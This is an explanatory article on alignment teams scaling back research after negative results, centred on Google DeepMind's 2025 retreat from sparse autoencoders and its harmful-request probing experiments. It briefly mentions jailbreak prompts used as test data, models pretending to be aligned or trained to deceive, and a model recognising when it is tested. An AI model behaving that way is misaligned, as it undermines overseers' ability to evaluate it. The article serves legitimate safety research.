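# How alignment research teams have cut back research directions after negative results

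## What counts as deliberately cutting back an alignment research direction?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some researchers train models to follow instructions or written principles. Others try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, test whether models deceive the people overseeing them, or work out mathematically how an idealised agent would reason. They work at companies that build the largest models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and at universities and small non-profits. Arb Research, which surveys the field every year, sorted the output of the twelve months to November 2025 into about 70 research agendas and estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year.

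Much alignment research is meant for future AI systems, so a team can seldom test directly whether its method will work. It has to judge from experiments on present models or from whether a theory seems to be making progress. Sometimes a team concludes from this evidence that a line of work has fallen short and moves people off it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did this in 2020 with research it had begun three years earlier. In 2022 Redwood Research, another non-profit, ended its attempt to build a filter against descriptions of people getting hurt. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team stepped back from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active units. Researchers hope each unit stands for a concept a person can understand.

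### What a team can cut

These three organisations cut different kinds of things. A project is a piece of work with its own question and end point. A research direction is a method or idea that can support many projects. A team's programme is all the work it has under way, which may include several directions.

Redwood cut a project, a filter that tested adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that people have deliberately found to make it fail. Redwood said at the time that it still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ideas available. Google DeepMind's team partly cut a direction when it stopped trying to improve sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. MIRI's decision comes closest to cutting a programme, because the research of 2017 had been its largest focus and had included several lines of work, although other research continued alongside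 it and afterwards.

The distinction matters because an experiment is stronger evidence about some of the three levels than others. It is direct evidence about the project it was part of. It is evidence about the direction only if there is some reason to think that other projects using the same idea would have had similar results, and about a programme only through the directions within it. For example, the failure of one classifier does not by itself show that adversarial training does not work.

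A direction also extends beyond any one team. Arb Research classifies work by "agenda", which is close to a direction as meant here, and its *Methodology* page describes an agenda as spanning papers and organisations "in a messy many-to-many relation". Some agendas have recognisable leaders, but others have none. The survey's example of a leaderless agenda is "iterative alignment", the everyday adjustment of models by training on their outputs. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 people work on it full time, and no one can call it off. A team can withdraw its own people, but others may carry on. In the same twelve months in which Google DeepMind's team stepped back from sparse autoencoders, Arb Research listed 44 outputs under sparse coding, which includes them.

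### Kinds of negative result

A negative result is a finding that a method did not do what its users expected, or did no better than something simpler. The documented cases include four kinds, which support rather different conclusions.

One kind of negative result is losing to a baseline, the simpler or standard method that researchers compare a new one against. A Google DeepMind team found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders were worse at spotting harmful requests than a linear probe, a plain classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. A method that loses to a baseline may still work tolerably well but not be worth the effort, and the comparison is only reliable if the baseline and task are well chosen.

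Another kind of negative result is missing a target set in advance. Redwood's researchers wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never let through a story continuation in which somebody got hurt, but they could still find failures by sampling at random. When a target is stated beforehand, there is little room to argue about whether the project fell short, but people can still disagree about what the shortfall means. A team that aims for near-perfect reliability can miss by a wide margin and still learn a good deal, or miss narrowly and learn almost nothing about the method.

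Progress can also be too slow for the time a team believes it has. MIRI (2020) gave this as part of its reason for cutting back. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that alignment research has a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking), and that work moving too slowly should give way to something with a real chance of finishing. This judgement depends on a forecast as well as on research results. Had Soares expected AGI a century later, the same results might have justified carrying on. Two teams could therefore agree about the results and disagree about whether to stop.

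The last kind of result is one too poorly executed to count either way. Strictly speaking, any of the other kinds can have this defect, so it is not a separate outcome. Redwood's project, for example, missed its target and was also inconclusive about the method. Its researchers wrote that they did not think they had shown adversarial training to fail, because mistakes in how they had trained the classifier could explain the outcome. MIRI's case is somewhat similar. Soares said he could not tell whether the research had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

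An inconclusive result does not always justify running a better experiment, because the time might be better spent on other work. Redwood's researchers had a list of things they would do differently, but they stopped because they judged that making those changes would more or less mean starting from scratch, and that they could learn faster on simpler tasks.

### A decision about the next researcher-year

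Deprioritising a research direction means moving people and computing power away from it without declaring it worthless. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the word about their sparse autoencoder work, qualifying it with "for the moment". They said they could imagine returning to it if a particularly important and tractable line of work turned up, or if others made significant progress on the method's main defects.

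The time already spent is gone whatever the team decides. What remains open is where the next year of a researcher's time will do most good. Call the present direction *A* and the best available alternative *B*. Moving the researcher makes sense when

*p*(A) × *v*(A) < *p*(B) × *v*(B) − *c*

Here *p* is the probability that one more researcher-year produces a useful advance, *v* is the value of that advance, and *c* is the loss from moving (skills that no longer apply, tools to rebuild, months of learning a new subject), measured in the same units as *v*. The value *v* should include whatever the year would teach, so that a year that settles a question in the negative still has some value.

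The inequality can hold even when *p*(A) is not close to zero. Suppose another year on *A* has a 10% chance of an advance, another year on *B* has a 20% chance, and the two advances would be worth the same. Then the researcher should leave *A* as long as the loss from switching is less than a tenth of the value of an advance. She can still think that *A* might well succeed eventually and hope that someone else continues it. After a bad result, it can also be right to stay if every alternative looks worse or the loss from switching is large enough.

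A negative result is one input among several. It lowers *p*(A), or occasionally *v*(A), and how far one failed experiment should lower them is a separate question. Smith and colleagues said their own experiments were "not enough to pivot on their own". They also weighed disappointing results from other groups, the small number of convincing successes anywhere, and other things they wanted to try, such as studying how further training changes a model's internals.

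The number of people already working on a direction also matters. If there are many, the best opportunities have probably been taken, and *p*(A) is lower for one more researcher than it was for the first. Smith and colleagues could therefore hold that future work on sparse autoencoders was valuable and also speculate that the field had put too much into them. These claims are compatible because one is about whether anyone should work on the method and the other is about how many people should.

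MIRI's decision fits the inequality less well. Many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the abandoned work and thought the projects might be rescued. Their objection was that time spent on a rescue "trades off against finding better and more promising alignment plans". But MIRI had no such plan yet, and its leaders were pessimistic about most of the other work in the field. The *B* on the right-hand side was therefore the search itself, and its value depended on plans nobody had thought of yet. One could object that this isn't a real comparison, since a team can always imagine something better than what it has. MIRI would presumably answer that the old work was moving too slowly to finish before the deadline, so *p*(A) was very small and the search didn't need to be especially promising to beat it. The strength of that answer depends on how sure one can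 be about the deadline.

The quantities also differ from person to person. Some of MIRI's staff left because their skills had suited the old lines of work, some tried to rescue those lines, and some turned to new experiments. For a researcher with years of specialised skill, *c* is large and *p*(A) may be higher than for a colleague, so a team that deprioritises a direction may reasonably leave a few people on it.

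Teams judge these numbers and give reasons, rather than measuring them. Writing the judgement as an inequality separates disagreements that are easily confused. A critic of a cutback may think that the team read its results too pessimistically, overrated the alternative, or overlooked the expertise lost in breaking up a skilled group, and each complaint needs different evidence.

### Which cases count

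Teams drop work for many reasons, most of them unrelated to results. A case counts as a deliberate cutback after negative results if the team itself publicly said it was scaling the work back and gave disappointing results as a reason. The results need not be the only reason, since requiring that would exclude the Google DeepMind and MIRI cases, where other considerations also played a part.

A case must include the team's own account because outsiders may notice that a group has stopped publishing on a subject, but they cannot tell from this whether the method failed, the money ran out, or the one person who cared about it took another job.

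The test excludes the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it never received anything close to that share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Leike publicly complained of "struggling for compute". OpenAI said that spreading the members across its research would help it meet its safety goals, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves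 ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*.

This was a large cut to alignment research, possibly more consequential than any of the cases that pass. But neither the company nor the departing leaders said the research had disappointed. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and Kahn described them as a success. The closest thing to a research reason came afterwards, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out an approach that, as Kahn read it, put much more weight on testing models under development than on theory about future ones. They based their argument on a general view of how safety work should proceed and cited no failed experiment. Results may have played some part in private, but the case fails the second half of the test because nobody said so.

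The test cannot count directions that teams dropped silently, so the cases that pass it over-represent teams that write openly about their work. The missing cases may well be numerous, because much research is never published. MIRI kept most of its work undisclosed by default and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative, so outsiders could hardly have noticed its retreat without the announcement. Departing employees may also have had reason to keep quiet. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made them sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Such an agreement does not forbid anyone to call a method a failure, but it could discourage them from writing frankly about why a project ended.

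Arb Research's survey keeps a "Graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive and a separate list for organisations that are active but published nothing in the year. To sort them, its compilers had to write to the people involved in most cases. They warn that a paper's or researcher's absence from the survey is not strong evidence about their relevance.

Individual researchers who drop a direction early may also be missing from the public record. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge, gets some toy results, and continues. The story is hypothetical, and Wentworth uses it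 to illustrate his complaint that the field ends up selecting for problems that yield visible output. If he is even partly right, the record of cutbacks is skewed too, because someone like Alice has no paper to retract or team to reorganise and so announces nothing. The public cases would then tend to involve directions that had gone far enough to have an experiment, a baseline or staff, and they can't be used to estimate how often alignment researchers give up on an idea.

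## Why did Google DeepMind scale back its sparse autoencoder research in 2025?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tries to explain what language models do by examining their internal computations. It is part of the AGI Safety & Alignment team, which *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes as the company's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. In April 2024, the interpretability team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. By March 2025, when Smith and colleagues announced the cutback, the team had come to doubt that the method would transform the field, the hope that had justified so much work on it.

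### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Many of these numbers respond to a range of apparently unrelated things instead of a single concept. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) set out the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. On this view, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and it represents far more concepts than the space has dimensions. The directions overlap, but this does little harm because only a few concepts are active on any one input.

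If the hypothesis is right, each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the problem is to find the set. A sparse autoencoder looks for it without any human labels. It starts by turning an activation *x*, a list of *n* numbers, into a much longer list *f* of *M* numbers:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

Here *E* is a matrix of learned weights, *b* is a learned offset, and each entry of *f* is one latent. The function σ keeps only a few latents active by setting the rest to zero. ReLU, the simplest choice, zeroes every negative entry. TopK keeps the *K* largest entries. The DeepMind team came to prefer JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any entry below it.

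The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the latents that remain:

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of the matrix *D* is a direction belonging to one latent, and *c* is another offset. The reconstruction *x̂* is therefore a sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by how strongly its latent is active. Training adjusts all these weights over billions of tokens to make the following loss small:

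*L*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second multiplies the number of active latents, ‖*f*‖₀, by a penalty λ, so activating another latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. With a high λ, the autoencoder uses very few latents and copies each activation badly. Lowering λ improves the copy, but if λ is too low, the autoencoder uses so many latents that people struggle to read its description of the activation. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) noted in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and total number of latents, using fewer active latents usually makes the copy less accurate.

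This loss does not depend on what the directions mean. Researchers hope that the directions that best reconstruct activations, using only a few at a time, are also the model's own concepts, and they check by reading the passages that activate each direction most strongly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model supposedly uses.

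### What the team had built by the end of 2024

Much of the team's work in 2024 went into improving the trade-off between the two terms of the loss. Earlier autoencoders had penalised the sum of the latents' values, because ordinary training can't optimise a simple count of active latents directly. But this penalty also makes the active latents too small. For example, for a single latent whose correct value is 1, with λ set to 1, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *f*. This is lowest at *f* = ½, so the autoencoder learns to give the latent half its correct value.

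The team's first remedy, the gated autoencoder of April 2024, separated the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of how active it is, and penalised only the decision. In typical settings it needed half as many active latents as the standard design to reconstruct with similar quality. JumpReLU, which followed in July, went back to penalising the number of active latents and approximated the training signal that this count doesn't provide. Its reconstructions were consistently more faithful than the gated autoencoder's at the same sparsity.

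The team judged these designs mainly on two measures. One was the average number of active latents. The other captured how much the language model suffers when researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's copies and let the model continue from there. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-authors expressed this as "loss recovered":

1 − (*C*(copy) − *C*(original)) / (*C*(zero) − *C*(original))

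*C* is the model's average error in predicting the next token when it runs on the original activations, the autoencoder's copies, or zeros. If the error is 2.0 with the originals, 2.4 with the copies and 10.0 with zeros, the autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss. This is a sensible test of how well the autoencoder copies activations, but neither a score of 95% nor a rise to 97% shows whether a model is lying.

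Progress on the main measures also hadn't visibly made the latents easier to understand. Human raters found the latents of JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders similarly interpretable, and a small double-blind study could not establish whether the gated design's latents were more or less interpretable than the standard design's. The team presented this as good news, since fidelity had improved without reducing interpretability.

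In the summer of 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. It covered every layer and sublayer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release held more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, although many of the latents probably overlapped. Training took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations. The cost of such training had held back research outside industry, so the team gave the weights away.

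Google DeepMind (2024) compared sparse autoencoders to a microscope for looking inside a language model. Lieberum and colleagues hoped that the approach, if it succeeded, would help people detect and fix hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour, and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents.

The researchers called sparse autoencoders an immature technique and wrote that the field had no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality. Their list of open problems included whether sparse autoencoders find the "true" concepts in a model, and whether the technique could improve performance on real tasks "compared to fair baselines". The first such task on the list was detecting or fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

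Sparse autoencoders had already proved hard to test against known answers. In its April 2024 update, Google DeepMind noted that language models offer no ground truth, meaning no independent list of the concepts they use. The team tried training autoencoders on very small artificial models, where such a list might exist, but ran into difficulties with one kind and decided that another was too simple to stand in for a language model. The team also used latents to steer models, adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour. This beat existing steering vectors in some cases and struggled in others. At the end of 2024 Neel Nanda, one of the leaders of the work, assessed how well the method worked and what its biggest problems were in Nanda (2024), *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

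### Testing the method on harmful requests

The next experiment was designed to get around the lack of ground truth. Smith and colleagues thought sparse autoencoders were clearly finding some structure, more than chance would produce. But the latents that activated on an arbitrary sentence typed into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, did not seem to match any clear explanation. The researchers thought current autoencoders were far from capturing a model's true concepts, and weren't sure that such concepts existed. An imperfect tool could still be worth having if it helped people do something useful, such as find out whether a model was only pretending to be aligned.

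The Google DeepMind team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious tasks later, they should already make something possible that was not easily possible without them. To test this, the team looked for a downstream task, meaning one that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability. It wanted a task that had an objective measure of success, mattered to other people, and seemed likely to give sparse autoencoders an advantage. Ideally they would beat a well-built baseline, but coming close with a different approach would also count in their favour.

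DeepMind's researchers chose to detect harmful intent, meaning prompts in which a user asks a model to do harm or help with it. They used Gemma 2 9B IT, Google's 9-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. They labeled each prompt by the request, not the reply, so a harmful prompt still counted as harmful when a jailbreak got the model to answer it.

The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a score *w*·*x* + *v* from an activation *x*. Researchers fit the weights *w* and offset *v* to labelled examples, and a higher score means that the prompt is more likely to be harmful. The probe is "dense" because it can use every number in the activation. The sparse alternative fits the same kind of classifier to only *k* of the autoencoder's latents, where *k* can be as small as 1.

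The team expected the dense probe to win on familiar data, since it learns from labels for exactly this task and an autoencoder trains without labels. It expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar data. A dense probe can easily pick up spurious correlations, which are cues that happen to go with the label in the training data. A probe limited to a few interpretable latents, such as ones for danger or violence, should be less likely to rely on those cues and should keep working when they change.

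To test this, the team used training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) data that differed in several ways. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing safeguards, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The OOD data came from other sources, including internal chat data and a benchmark of harmless prompts that look toxic and that models often wrongly refuse.

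The team then made many of the prompts harder to classify. It added jailbreaks to harmful requests. Of the six jailbreaks, most asked the model to play a role, and one was a string of text that earlier researchers had found by automated search. Four appeared in training and the other two only in the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The team also embedded potentially harmful text in innocuous tasks, such as counting the words. The OOD set used new innocuous tasks, which asked for the text in capitals or for synonyms of its key words. A probe that had only learned to flag alarming words would fail on these prompts. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same distribution, and 3,850 OOD examples.

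The team got its most reliable results from layer 20. Each token in a prompt has its own activations, and taking the highest value across the whole prompt generally worked best. Using only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because the model collects information about the request there.

After disappointing first results, the team wondered whether the autoencoders' training data had put them at a disadvantage. Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the instruction-tuned model had been trained only on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, never on the model's own replies in conversation, so they might have lacked latents for things that mostly come up in chat. The team trained some new autoencoders on chat data alone and continued training the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, and the team used continued training for the main comparison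 because it was easier.

### What the probes could and couldn't do

The metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data, which included new datasets, jailbreaks and innocuous tasks.

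Probes on a single sparse autoencoder latent did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit the training data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data improved these probes considerably. In some cases the best single latent came close to the linear probe, but it still did worse.

Probes on several latents did better, though it is somewhat unclear how many they needed. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that these probes could fit the training set with roughly 20 latents, but in their detailed results they say that five or more largely closed the gap to the linear probe, with a small gap generally remaining. They may have been using different standards of a good fit. Either way, a modest number of latents was enough on familiar data. On the out-of-distribution set, the same probes were distinctly worse than the linear probe, although the team had predicted they would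 be better. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions, *x̂*, instead of the original activations. Few people would do this in practice, but it shows whether the reconstructions keep the information needed for the task. The table lists the scores of the linear probe trained on the original activations, and how much worse the probes trained on reconstructions did.

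| | Training | Same distribution, unseen | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss from using the original autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss after further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data the loss is negligible. On out-of-distribution data it is about 27 times larger for the original autoencoder and 16 times larger for the retrained one. These probes could use everything the autoencoder had preserved, so a limit of five or 20 latents can't explain the result. The reconstruction was missing something in the activation that helped the linear probe handle unfamiliar prompts. An autoencoder could lose this information and still have an excellent reconstruction score, because the score is averaged over ordinary text, which contains very few disguised harmful requests.

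The size of the gaps is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, many variations in how the team trained the autoencoders made no significant difference, including adding the probing prompts to the training mix. Smith and colleagues found this curious and suggested that the experiment might be too noisy to show small effects. Second, the task was easier than it looked. A baseline scored 0.999, so sparse autoencoders could have matched it but not visibly beaten it. Their failure to match it is still informative, but a harder task might have shown more about whether the method has any advantage of its own.

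### Why the prediction failed

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations, which have different consequences for the method. They note that a probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data: noise, which does not carry over even to new examples of the same sort; spurious correlations, which hold in the original distribution but break outside it; and true signal. Both kinds of probe classified new examples from the original distribution almost perfectly, so with this much data both had ignored the noise. The difference must therefore lie in how well they told signal from spurious correlation.

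One explanation is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few basic concepts, so no short list of latents would capture it, even in a perfect autoencoder. That would be a fundamental problem if harmful intent is typical of what people want to detect. Another is that harmful intent is a vague category that depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the prompts, although that would make it hard to explain why the linear probe generalised so well.

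The particular autoencoders may also have been flawed. They may have learned the relevant concepts in a muddled form or missed some of them, leaving the probe with only approximations. Better training might fix either problem. Finally, an autoencoder may represent accidental cues as cleanly as it represents danger or violence, in which case there was little reason to expect a sparse probe to use the relevant concepts instead of the accidental cues. Removing the latents that look accidental could then improve the probe, but the team had in effect already done this when it cleaned its data.

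The team guessed that several of these factors contributed. In hindsight, it was also much less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The result is therefore weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders, because an ideal one might also have failed the test.

A commenter on the post thought the comparison with linear probes was unfair. The latents are computed from the activation and lose some of its information, so a linear probe on the activation starts with an advantage. More importantly, sparse autoencoders are supposed to find the concepts that the model itself uses, but the team had started with a human concept and looked for it. If the model's notion of harm correlated very highly, but not perfectly, with the human one, an autoencoder that found the model's notion exactly would still do worse than a probe fitted to the human labels.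 The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse, as a better test.

This may well be right about the model's concepts, but it doesn't justify using sparse autoencoders in practice. A company that wants to catch harmful requests needs to detect what people consider harmful, and the linear probe did that better and at lower cost.

### Finding faults in the data

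Sparse autoencoders did have one success in the project. While working on an early version of the datasets, the team looked at which latents best separated the harmless Alpaca prompts from the harmful HarmBench ones, and one of the best seemed to be a latent for question marks. They checked the data and found that only Alpaca contained questions and all the harmful examples were instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for a question mark. The team found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before making its comparisons.

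The linear probe also benefited from the data cleaning. Without it, the probe would presumably have learned the same accidental cues and generalised worse, so the autoencoders contributed to its near-perfect OOD score. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders. Researchers can ordinarily use both tools, and inspecting latents before training a linear probe might work better than training the probe alone.

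It is uncertain how much better sparse autoencoders are than linear probes at revealing faults in a dataset. The team wasn't sure it would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, without reading through the data by hand. But Kantamneni and colleagues, who were testing sparse autoencoders at about the same time, had found similar faults by looking at the texts on which a linear probe responds most strongly, and the team thought this would probably have worked here too. One advantage of using an autoencoder is that it doesn't have to be trained on the model one cares about. The faults are in the data, so latents from Gemma 2 could reveal them before anyone trains a probe on a larger model.

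### What the team stopped and what it kept

Smith and colleagues explained that the probing result would not have changed the team's direction by itself, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited sparse autoencoders and any one failure might only mean that someone had picked the wrong task. The team changed direction because of the wider evidence. If the method were a big step forward, they argued, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which it clearly beat simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues, Farrell and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues had reported negative results on probing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering, respectively. The few successes with a clear comparison to a baseline were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. The team had worked on sparse autoencoders in the hope that they would make models easy to interpret with a little extra work,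 and it no longer expected this. Nor did it expect this of closely related methods such as transcoders, which use sparse latents to imitate what part of a network computes.

Google DeepMind stopped its research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders. The March post describes some of the last of this work, an attempt to deal with latents that fire on more than about a tenth of all tokens and are often uninterpretable. The sparsity penalty in the loss encourages these latents because, on average, it depends only on the sum of the latents' firing rates. Ten latents that fire on every token incur the same penalty as 10,000 that each fire on one token in a thousand. The team added another penalty that grows with the square of the firing rate, which removed most of these latents and made reconstruction slightly worse.

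The team couldn't tell whether the result was a better autoencoder. The frequent latents might have represented something real that nobody had learned to interpret, or the new penalty might have split each of them into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret. Interpretability scores didn't resolve this. The usual procedure asks a language model to describe each latent and then predict from the description where it fires, and averages the results over all latents. An autoencoder could therefore score well by devoting most of its latents to particular pairs of words while a few uninterpretable ones did most of the reconstruction. The team recommended giving more weight to latents that fire often. It had not tried the new autoencoders on downstream tasks, and one member commented under the post that they would probably have checked the idea further had they been continuing with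 this research.

The researchers moved to other questions about models' internals and named three: comparing models before and after further training, interpreting models that other researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. They could still use sparse autoencoders, especially to explore puzzling behaviour when nobody knows what to look for.

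The team said it might return to sparse autoencoders if others made progress on their main defects. It was encouraged that Matryoshka autoencoders, which make a fairly small change to the loss, seemed to have substantially reduced feature absorption. This defect occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples because a more specific latent fires instead. Smith and colleagues thought this work was a good model for others, who could pick a known defect, try to understand its cause, change something, and check that the defect had shrunk. They wanted much less effort to go into small gains on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and suggested looking for ways to train autoencoders of acceptable quality with less compute.

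In December 2025, the team released a new set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The release used several ideas from the period around the March decision. Every autoencoder for a base model had a counterpart trained further for the chat version, and the training loss included a Matryoshka component and a penalty on latents that fire too often. The team repeated that fundamental research on such tools remained a low priority. A release of this size still takes a good deal of work, so the team mainly cut back its search for better designs, and much less its work supplying existing ones to other people.

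### The team's later view of its 2024 work

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, the Google DeepMind team announced that it was giving up the ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would choose problems for their bearing on whether AGI goes well. It cited its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders as a cautionary example. The researchers thought they had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if they had measured themselves on proxy tasks, which stand in for a goal concerning future models, instead of on reconstruction and sparsity.

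The Google DeepMind team had taken up sparse autoencoders to find out whether the method could turn any activation into something readable. The team felt it had learned little either way in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on the subject. The method had scaled to the largest models, and some new designs had lower reconstruction error, but the team did not know how to interpret these results. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and no one could say how small the error needed to be or what reducing it would let people do. The error also showed no sign of disappearing, because larger autoencoders kept picking up concepts that smaller ones had left out.

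By contrast, the team thought it had learned a lot from practical tasks, including the failed prediction about harmful intent. It concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as signs inside a model of whether it knows facts about a person. When researchers already know what they want to study, they do better to build a dataset for it. In the harmful-intent project, the linear probe was better at detecting harmful requests, which was the team's goal, but the latents revealed a giveaway question mark in the data that the team hadn't known about.

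A case from 2025 seemed to support the same view. Anthropic's researchers wanted to make their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise when it was being tested. Their best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The DeepMind team admitted that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier. It also cited a counterexample by Nguyen and colleagues, in which classifiers built on sparse autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though even there they did worse on English-only data.

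The claim that 2024 could have gone much faster is harder to assess, but the team's own record gives it some support. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed jailbreak detection against fair baselines as an open problem, and they had just released autoencoders for the model the team later used. Most of what the experiment needed was therefore available about seven months before the March 2025 result. However, an earlier failure would have been easier to blame on poor autoencoders, and the March result carried weight partly because the team had spent a year making better ones.

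## What did other groups find when they tested sparse autoencoders?

Smith and colleagues relied on other groups' results on probing, steering and unlearning when they decided to cut back their work on sparse autoencoders, but those results are less independent than they look. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of the DeepMind team co-authored the probing study, and Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the team's gated autoencoder, co-authored the unlearning study. All three groups ran experiments on Google's Gemma models. The probing and steering groups also used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, so a flaw specific to that release could have contributed to more than one failure.

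### Probing across 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked much the same question as Smith and colleagues but on far more tasks. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Some labels were easy to predict, such as whether a phrase mentions a living room, and others were meant to be hard, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They fed each prompt to Gemma 2 9B, recorded the activation at the last token, and trained probes to predict the label from it. They also replicated the core results on a Llama model with a different set of autoencoders.

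To build a sparse probe, they averaged each latent's activity over the "yes" examples and over the "no" examples, took the *k* latents with the largest difference between the two averages, and fitted a classifier to those alone. They used *k* = 16 for probes that were easier to interpret and *k* = 128 for better performance. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations: a linear probe, a linear probe on a compressed version of the activation, nearest-neighbour matching, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

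Trying dozens of sparse probes and reporting only the best one can make autoencoders look more useful than they are. To avoid this, the researchers picked whichever method scored best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then tested it on new data. They did this once with only the baselines and again with sparse probes added, and took the difference in performance on the new data as the value of having autoencoders. The difference can be negative, because a sparse probe may win on the validation data by luck and displace a method that would do better on new data.

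With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected a gain in this setting, since an ordinary probe trained on plenty of data leaves little room for improvement. They did expect a gain when the data were poor, much as the DeepMind team had on unfamiliar prompts, and tested four such conditions.

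| Condition | What varied | Compared with | Result for sparse probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best of the five baselines | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Best of the five baselines | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Linear probe | No meaningful average gain |
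| OOD data | Eight datasets with translated or altered prompts | Linear probe | Often worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so choosing a method by validation score made little sense. The researchers instead compared one sparse probe with one linear probe.

The out-of-distribution result matches what the DeepMind team found with harmful requests. Kantamneni and colleagues explained one failure, in which a latent that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English phrases but 0.64 on French ones. When they had the words "living room" translated into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English than on any translation, and it did not fire on the French at all. People reading its top examples would reasonably have labelled it "living room", but it was closer to a detector for the English phrase.

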